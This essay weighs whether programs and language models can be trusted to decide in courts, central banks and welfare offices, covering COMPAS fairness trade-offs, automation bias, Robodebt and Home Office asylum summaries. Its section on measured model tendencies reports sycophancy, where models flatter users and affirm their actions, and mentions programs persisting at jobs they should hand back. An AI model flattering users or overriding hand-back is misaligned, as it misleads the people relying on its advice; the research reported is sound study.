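In this table, "person" includes the judges, managers and forecasters in the studies above. The entries on the pension program and Chile's telex network repeat results from the earlier prototypes.

| | System against person | Person with system against person alone | Institution before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A program chose better than New York judges in a simulation. In Dane County the score alone was harsher than the judge. Language models followed precedent or the expected legal answer more closely than federal judges. | No measurable gain in accuracy in Dane County. More releases in Utah, with a value that depends on the weights. No detectable gain in safety in Virginia. | More releases in Mecklenburg County without more missed court dates or new charges, but alongside other reforms. Early gains in releases faded in Kentucky. |
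| **Economy** | The best AI forecasters were about level with professionals in 2026 on ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts remain largely untested. | Staff stayed longer when firms used a job test, and managers who often overruled it made worse hires. | The British pension program paid back its cost in under a year, with no published count of errors before and after. |
| **Politics** | The same forecasting results apply. For choices between ends there is no agreed score. | In a 2024 experiment, people with a strong AI assistant forecast better than people with a weaker one. The experiment did not test their decisions. | Officials credited Chile's telex network with helping to supply Santiago during the 1972 strike, with nothing to compare it with. |

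## Whether a system without motives can be trusted to decide

Someone may accept that a program forecasts as well as any expert and still not want it to decide, because it has no motives. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this objection. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's sentences back into questions, and he was startled by how deeply people became involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and may get some of them right. But he argues that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

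John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took the book to mean that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but thought it would learn about the world so differently from a person that its intelligence would stay alien to some human affairs. Recent progress in AI therefore doesn't refute him. In the longer version of the passage that Berry (2024) gives in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum ends more cautiously than he begins, saying that we shouldn't now give computers tasks that demand wisdom because we don't now know how to make them wise. This claim depends on the current state of the art and could stop being true, which is hard to reconcile with "always and necessarily".

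### Four meanings of motivation

People who say that a machine lacks motivation may mean that it has no drive to act and persist. A housing officer who finds the landlord's name missing from a file may keep telephoning until somebody answers, while a rule-based program stops when no rule applies. This is now the weakest form of the objection, because an office can have software check every file for blanks each night, and language models can keep working on a task for hours. A program can even be too persistent and keep trying to finish a job that it should have handed back.

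People who distrust such a system may mean instead that it has no stake in the result. A builder who will live in the house he builds has a reason to make it sound, but a program loses nothing if it wrongly refuses Ruth's claim. Weizenbaum's remark about alien intelligence is also relevant, because a program has never had to find money for rent.

Caring about getting a case right is different from having a stake in it. A good judge gains nothing from either verdict but may lie awake over a piece of evidence that doesn't fit. Weizenbaum's dispute with McCarthy about psychotherapy by computer was largely about care. McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. In Ruth's case, the objection is that nobody has considered her as a person, even if the sum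 is right. This won't persuade anyone who judges decisions only by their results, but care affects results too, because an officer who cares may ask about a fact that the form leaves out. Weizenbaum also admitted that many surgeons come to see their patients as mere objects, so a human decision-maker won't necessarily care either.

Finally, people may mean that a machine can't answer for its decisions, which requires giving its reasons and accepting blame for bad decisions. In 1972, as Berry recounts, Weizenbaum warned that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. A program can print its reasons, but it can't feel ashamed of them or resign. The law can hold a person responsible instead, though that person may know little about the case.

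### Is it good to have no stake?

Bibel saw human self-interest as the fault that needed curing, so he considered a machine's lack of self-interest a merit. This answers the objection about stakes, but not the ones about care or answerability, and how good an answer it is depends on the office the machine would hold.

The argument for trusting a system without motives is strongest for judges. The law already requires judges to withdraw from cases in which they have an interest, and the harm can be serious when they don't. In the 2000s two judges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, took about 2.8 million dollars from people connected with private juvenile detention centres, while one of them locked up children for minor offences. Ordinary ambition can also affect judges' decisions. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman (2013) found that elected judges in Washington State gave sentences about 10 percent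 longer near the end of their terms, when they faced the voters, than at the beginning. A program doesn't face election, but a judge also needs care, and sympathy of the kind that swayed the federal judges in the war crimes experiment can be part of that.

Central bankers set interest rates, and many countries have made their central banks independent because governments like a boom before an election. In 1971 and 1972, President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the head of the Federal Reserve, for easier money. A program would be immune to that kind of pressure, but the job may require a particular motive. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a society should deliberately appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do, because firms and unions will then expect lower inflation and set prices and wages accordingly.

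Bibel's reply mostly fails for elected ministers. Ministers who want to keep their jobs have to care what voters think, so their self-interest gives voters influence over them. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) compared Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors who couldn't, and found that the first group misappropriated 27 percent less money. A program wouldn't steal, so it doesn't need that particular restraint. But voters who disliked its decisions would have no influence over it, and would have to put pressure on the people who set its goals.

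### The goal comes from someone

A system without a stake in the result still needs a goal. A rule that the economist John Taylor published in 1993 makes this easy to see, because a central bank could run it on a pocket calculator:

```
interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap
```

The Taylor rule recommends an interest rate based on inflation and the output gap, which is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than its normal level. If inflation is 4 percent and the gap is −3 percent, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 5.5 percent. Some economists prefer a weight of 1 on the output gap instead of 0.5, which gives 4 percent. The higher rate brings inflation down faster, while the lower rate protects more jobs in the meantime. A calculator can compute both rates, but it can't help choose between them because it has no preference between these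 goals.

According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum drew a similar distinction between deciding, a computation that can be programmed, and choosing, the product of judgement. Bibel accepted part of this, since he wrote that people would first have to agree on worldwide objectives, based on a kind of global ethics. His machine would be disinterested only in pursuing aims that people with interests of their own had already given it.

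### One risk score and two kinds of fairness

"Treat everyone fairly" sounds like a goal that a disinterested system could simply carry out. The dispute over COMPAS shows why it isn't. COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to rate how likely a defendant is to commit another offence. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting any score above 4 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

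| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the two middle rows of percentages and called the score biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, pointed to the last row and replied that a rating of higher risk meant nearly the same for both groups. Both were right about the figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects them in one equation:

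```
FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)
```

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who will be arrested again.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share rated high risk among people who will not be arrested again.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share rated low risk among people who will be.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who are then arrested again.

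Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 400 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.25.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be arrested again | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, rated high risk (60%) | 120 | 60 |
| Everyone rated high risk, if 60% of them are to be arrested again | 200 | 100 |
| Rated high risk by mistake | 80 | 40 |
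| Will not be arrested again | 200 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 80/200 = 0.40 | 40/300 = 0.13 |

A harmless person in group A is three times as likely to get a high rating as a harmless person in group B, although nobody has treated the groups differently. Raising group B's false positive rate to 0.40 while still catching the same 60 people would mean flagging 120 harmless people there instead of 40. Only a third of group B's high ratings would then be correct, compared with 60 percent in group A. A judge who knew this would have good reason to give a high rating less weight for group B, and the groups would again be treated unequally.

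Changing the algorithm doesn't help, because the equation only counts people and applies to any way of sorting them, including a judge's intuition. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates: a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who will not. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

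Better prediction reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example fall to 0.10 and 0.03. But harmless people in group A are still three times as likely to get a high rating, because the ratio depends only on the base rates.

The base rates are also open to dispute. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online analysis of the same data, points out that they count new charges, not new crimes. If the police charge black suspects more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in *p* comes from policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it does not resolve the main dispute.

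Sex raises the same kind of choice. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men with a high score reoffended, but only 48 percent of women. A separate scale for women would make a given score indicate the same risk for both sexes, but it would give a man and a woman with identical records different scores. Northpointe sold such a scale, but Broward County didn't use it.

In a later reply to the company, ProPublica quoted the view that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. The sentencer wants to know what a rating means, while a harmless defendant wants to know how likely he was to get it. A system with no stake in the matter has no reason to favor either perspective, so whoever sets its goal has to choose between them, and a contractor who never considers the question will do so unintentionally.

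### Could everyone choose the goal together?

One answer is to let the people affected choose and have the machine combine their preferences. Suppose three county commissioners rank three guarantees by importance: that a high rating means the same for each group, that false alarms are equally common in each group, and that misses are equally common in each group.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
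| Commissioner 1 | same meaning | equal false alarms | equal misses |
| Commissioner 2 | equal false alarms | equal misses | same meaning |
| Commissioner 3 | equal misses | same meaning | equal false alarms |

Two of the three voters prefer "same meaning" to "equal false alarms", two prefer "equal false alarms" to "equal misses", and two prefer "equal misses" to "same meaning". These majority preferences form a cycle, so the order in which the options are put to a vote determines the result.

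The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three modest requirements. If every voter prefers one option to another, the result must rank it higher. The order of two options in the result must depend only on how voters rank those two. No single voter may always get their way.

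The theorem is narrower than some people suggest. Circles don't arise if the options lie on a line, such as higher or lower spending, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. A rule can also avoid the theorem's result by taking into account how strongly people feel, but someone then has to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, as PERSUADER's developer did for the company and the union. A machine can apply any of these rules once people have chosen one.

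### What researchers have measured in language models

The discussion so far has assumed that the system has no leanings of its own. That is roughly true of Ruth's three rules, but not of language models. After learning from text, a language model is trained further using ratings of its answers by people or other programs. This training leaves it with tendencies that affect its advice, whether or not it has motives.

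The most studied tendency is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too agreeable, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites such a withdrawal as evidence that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

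In one test in the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues gave models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases. The comparable figure for people was zero, but only because the researchers had chosen posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. Their live experiment is stronger evidence. In it, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than the other group did. They also rated the model's answers as better. According to Fortune (2026), participants judged flattering and non-flattering answers to be about equally objective, so a minister with a flattering adviser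 might not notice the flattery.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as flattery only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt, since some users are right. When they put a description of the user directly before the question, such agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A long neutral text in the same place lowered it slightly, so the longer prompt didn't cause the rise. They used another language model to grade the answers, and it matched human judgements on about 92 percent of the items they checked.

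The same study examined a common explanation for the tendency, that models learn to flatter because the people who rate their answers like flattery. In three large collections of such ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 11, 9 and 1.5 percentage points. But the collections differed greatly when a user made an unsound moral claim. The margin in favour of agreement was then 23 points among visitors to a public website and −2 points among annotators recruited in five countries by another project. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with automatic graders. Grading that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 3 points more inappropriate agreement than grading that played them down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows a possible cause but not how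 common it is.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) avoided automatic graders by asking 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. It tested both options each time to cancel any preference a model had between them. Models agreed with a plain question 48 percent of the time. Adding "right?" lowered agreement to 41 percent, and newer models were more resistant to it than older ones. But "maybe?" raised agreement to 68 percent, and agreement was 24 points higher than with the plain question when the user first said that they had settled on the name. Compared with the plain question, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less with "right?" and 48 points more when the user had already settled on the name. A company that tested its model only with "right?" would therefore wrongly conclude that it had fixed the model's tendency to agree with users.

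The effect of "right?" also depends on the wording of the plain question. It lowered agreement by 17 points when Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?" instead of whether Luna was the better choice, and made almost no difference when he listed both names. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that sycophancy in six models increases as the user sounds more committed, which seems to contradict Parikh's results. The findings may be compatible, because saying that one has settled on a name is also a commitment. Bhalla and Gligorić brought sycophancy close to zero by having models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired.

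Political slant is harder to measure because there is no agreed neutral answer to use as a baseline. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw a slant. The study measured impressions, and an accurate answer can look slanted to a reader who has the facts wrong. Anthropic (2025) instead gave models 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it, and checked whether the two answers were equally helpful. Its own Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. A model could do well on this test and still lean left when someone asks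 it what the government should do. Anthropic also used one of its own models to grade the answers.

A third group of studies tests whether a model's choices reflect stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models had fewer of these, so assigning each outcome a value predicted their choices quite well. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developer probably did not intend.

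Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected that such results depend heavily on the format of the question. When a model has to pick one of two lives, small habits, such as favouring the first option, can look like values. When they let the model say that it had no preference, it mostly did. This is a serious objection to the exchange rate between lives, but it doesn't show that models have no stable tendencies. In Parikh's study the size and even the direction of the effect changed with the wording, but the models that resisted "right?" most under one wording also tended to do so under the others.

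### Motives that nobody chose

Critics of rule programs complained that a machine has no motives, and Bibel could answer that it was therefore impartial. These findings undermine that answer, because a model can lean toward whoever is asking without gaining anything by it. A court clerk who mentions which side he finds convincing may get a draft judgment for that side, and a minister whose assistant has stored her speeches may get her own opinions back with better arguments.

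Companies have some control over these tendencies. They write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly, and OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model. But much of what researchers have found looks like a side effect of other choices, such as who rated the answers or how highly a grader scored empathy. This differs from a parliament choosing a central banker for her dislike of inflation, because the parliament knows which tendency it is selecting.

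Such leanings are also harder to check than written rules, but a housing office could still test for them. It could submit 200 old claims twice each, once with a note that the officer thinks the tenant qualifies and once with a note that the officer thinks otherwise. If the recommendation changes for 14 claims, it depended on the officer's opinion in 7 percent of cases. The office would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and the test would detect only the leaning it was designed to find.

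## What happens when advice becomes the decision

A program with a hidden bias does limited harm as long as the officer who reads its advice still judges the case. An office can lose this safeguard gradually, without anyone choosing to give it up, or a government can remove it on purpose, as Australia's did in 2015.

### How an office stops checking

Suppose Ruth's housing office has five officers. Each has 450 working minutes a day and decides 15 claims, at 30 minutes each. The office then buys a program that recommends a decision on every claim. Checking a recommendation properly takes 18 minutes. Advice could then turn into delegation like this:

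1. The workload grows. An officer can now handle 25 claims a day, so three officers can do the work of five, and the office doesn't replace two who leave.
2. A time limit starts to matter. In a hard winter the number of claims rises by half, and the law requires an answer within 30 days. The three officers now have 12 minutes for a check that takes 18.
3. Checking starts to look pointless. If the program is right 98 percent of the time, a careful officer finds one mistake in 50 claims, which is one in 15 hours of checking. Automation bias does the rest, and officers begin to accept whatever looks plausible.
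4. Disagreeing costs more than agreeing. An officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a justification to reject it. If she rejects a correct recommendation, the mistake is hers. If she accepts a wrong one, she can blame the program.
5. The skill disappears. New officers have never decided a claim from the beginning, and the experienced ones retire. After some years, nobody could check the program properly even with 30 minutes per claim.

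The letters to tenants still carry an officer's name. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this situation, in which a person remains responsible for the final decision but the system shapes their judgement by shifting their attention and confidence.

The change would be hard to see in the office's own figures. When 20 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, officers who catch all 20 agree with the program 98 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for officers who catch none. The office could learn more by slipping in some claims with known errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that such a test must measure whether people leave correct output alone, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

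### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission if she refuses Ruth because the program wrongly recommends it. She makes an error of omission if she fails to notice that a landlord is the tenant's uncle because the program didn't flag him.

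In recent experiments where people give their own answer first, they sometimes abandon it for wrong advice, but fairly rarely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. People abandoned their first answer for wrong advice from an AI system at rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent in the two samples. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates on average, but in 7 percent of cases a wrong suggestion led them to give up a correct estimate.

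The effect can be much larger when the advice is there from the start. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with the other experiments, but *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. In most offices, the recommendation is already on the screen when the officer opens the file.

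Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the other studies that did so found much weaker bias. Experienced staff with enough time may therefore be less prone to it, but a benefits clerk with a daily target is under pressure to work quickly, as the online workers were.

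The evidence for the individual steps varies. There is good evidence that people disagree less when disagreeing takes effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on time pressure. Some studies found that people relied more on automation when they were short of time, while others found that they relied on it less.

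Medicine provides the best recent evidence on the loss of skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and 22 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed, but the drop appeared within months.

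Having the program explain its recommendations doesn't reliably solve this problem. One experiment cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations do help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Ruth's printout meets that condition for her income, because anyone can add 1,250 and 500, but a paragraph on why her rent is reasonable probably doesn't.

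### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its designers removed the human check to save money, rather than letting it lapse gradually.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. But the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The program spread each total evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported, as the Federal Court of Australia explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

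Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income while on benefit. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while working | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
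| Income per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | 600 − 0.6 × 900 = A$60 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × 540 = A$7,020 |

With the 10 percent penalty the scheme could add, she would get a demand for A$7,722, although she owes nothing. Both columns show the correct total for the year. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the program would have put A$2,000 into each of the right fortnights and found no debt, but employers only had to name the financial year.

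Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had warned about the mistake in 2017, though he thought then that the government couldn't possibly have made it.

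The program was a simple set of rules, much closer to Ruth's three than to a language model. A printout like hers would have shown that the income of A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit was an assumption.

### From a reason to look to proof of debt

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, described the earlier practice in a report partly reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year the department chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for details. The comparison was decision support because it identified files for officers to investigate.

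Under Robodebt, the discrepancy became sufficient proof unless the person could explain it. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers would have needed 43 years to work through them at the old pace. By the end of 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that, in the scheme's online phase, there was no meaningful human intervention in calculating debts or notifying people of them.

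The burden of proof now lay with the recipients, and the Commission described how hard it was to meet:

- People had to document earnings from as long as five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since gone out of business.
- The designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, so that people would have to answer online.
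- Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. At that rate, 12,000 of every 20,000 letters would go unanswered, and the program would then use the averaged income.
- Some people logged on and confirmed that the total for the year was correct. Nobody had warned them that the program would average it and raise a debt.

The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of the money from tax refunds and bank accounts. Some of the debts that followed Robodebt letters were valid, because people sent in payslips that showed a real overpayment. But officers used to collect that evidence before raising a debt.

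Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that income averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later omitted both the legal risk and the word "averaging", and falsely stated that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By the end of May 2017 an administrative tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government didn't appeal those decisions, but it kept using averaging and conceded the point in court only in November 2019.

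The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's verdict that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". The Commission found that officials had colluded to hide that the scheme had no legal basis, and that the Ombudsman and other watchdogs had done nothing effective to stop it. It also found very little fraud in the welfare system, although ministers had talked about it a great deal.

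The government promised to refund what it had collected, and in November 2020 it agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved the settlement in June 2021 saw little evidence that those in charge had known the scheme was unlawful. Documents that the Commission later published led to a new claim that officials had known it was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, as set out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including for people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. Others can choose between an individual assessment and a fixed payment, which is A$1,000 or A$1,750 depending on their case. The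 last payments should arrive by July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion. That is well above the savings it had expected from the whole package.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office uses two language-model tools to help with asylum claims, but officials still make the decisions. One tool summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers questions about government information on conditions in the applicant's country. The department tested both in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

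| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the tool / without it | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users not (fully) confident in the output | 23% | 5% |
| Effect on the quality of decisions | none seen | none seen |

Staff recorded their own times, and the 23 percent for the summaries comes from only 26 survey responses. The last row has a bigger problem, because specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9 percent that were wrong or incomplete. The pilot therefore showed that expert-checked summaries didn't make decisions worse, but it couldn't show what officials would do with bad ones.

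The Home Office introduced the search tool for all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group that opposes AI in immigration decisions, investigated both tools with help from two members of parliament. Its October 2026 paper, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses the tools, so they can't correct a summary that leaves out part of their story. It refused to release the models' instructions or details of staff training, and plans no independent audit.

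Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that experts sampled 203 summaries out of an estimated 70,000 cases, which is the source of the 0.3 percent. They failed 22 percent at a first assessment and 30 of 56 at a second stage. Open Rights Group counts those 30 as 15 percent of the whole sample. It admits that the criteria for failing are unclear, so the comparison with the pilot's 9 percent is rough. If the sample was representative and the 15 percent is right, officials received about 10,000 unfit summaries in four months. The search tool has no regular quality check, and a minister confirmed in August that testing had ended.

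The same report found that the monthly number of initial decisions had fallen by about 42 percent since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. Staffing and the mix of cases may also have changed, so these figures don't show that the tools slowed the work, but they don't support the promised time savings either.

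The government has defended the tools mainly with the results of the pilot. In March 2026 the minister Alex Norris cited the 23 minutes in a written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces. The department also stresses that officials can't use either tool by itself to make a decision, and that no one interviewed in the pilot felt a summary had influenced their decision. But people affected by automation bias seldom notice it. An applicant might mention on page 34 that the police visited her brother after she fled, and the summary might leave this out. An official who has read the summary may then skim page 34 and still believe that he judged the case himself.

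Both tools use GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably leave out less, but better summaries would give officials even less reason to open the transcript.

### A bank deposit that counted as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with almost nothing. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the system in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. A program compares each application with government databases and the applicant's bank account, and in many cases its result has been final.

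One test for income was whether any money had arrived in the account. A woman whose cousin sent her R700 to buy medicine for their grandmother would therefore seem to have an income. She could appeal, but the appeal process was online too.

The grant reached 16 million people at first and 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at 18.3 million. Some of the people who lost the grant may have had an income and others may not have managed to apply, so the fall doesn't measure the program's errors. But it allowed the government to cut the budget by billions of rand.

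In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026.

### Which failures came from the machine

Human clerks would have prevented some of these failures but would probably have repeated others.

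| Failure | Main cause | With human clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging a year's income over fortnights | Wrong rule | The same false debts if they followed the rule, but far fewer each year |
| Counting any deposit as income | Wrong rule | A clerk could ask what the money was for, if the rules allowed it |
| Counting earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match | Wrong data | A clerk would often recognise two spellings of one firm |
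| Leaving a fact out of an asylum summary | Wrong data | Officials miss facts too, though different officials miss different ones |
| Sending out debts that no officer had seen | Missing review | Someone would at least have opened the file |
| Leaving the telephone number off the letters | Policy choice | Managers could have told clerks not to take calls |
| Continuing after about 29 tribunal decisions | Policy choice | Ministers could have done the same |

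People were applying the bad averaging rule before the online system did. In 2015 the Australian department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. But at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed almost 22 years to reach 433,000 people, which would have given tribunals, journalists and the clerks themselves more time to object.

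Programs also make errors more uniform. If one clerk in a hundred misreads a rule, about one claimant in a hundred suffers, whereas a programmer's misreading harms every claimant the rule applies to. Correcting the program once then protects all of them in future. Although Bibel's legislative system would have made the averaging rule easy to replace, the Australian government did not want to replace it.

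Without review by officers, the other mistakes became disasters. Leaving out that review was a policy choice, because the expected savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. Authorities also acted on suspicion without an adequate check in the Dutch childcare benefits affair and in Michigan, where a program called MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

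### Clerks make mistakes too

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that these scandals are little evidence of how the programs compare with ordinary administration. In the United States, where state caseworkers decide most SNAP claims, the Department of Agriculture estimated that wrong payments came to 10.9 percent of food benefits in the 2024 fiscal year. Claimants' mistakes caused some of these errors. In Britain, only about half of the asylum decisions that the Home Office sampled in 2023–24, before it introduced either tool, met its own quality standard. A fair test of the summaries would compare the facts they leave out with the facts that officials miss when they read 50 pages on their own, but neither the pilot nor the later sampling made that comparison.

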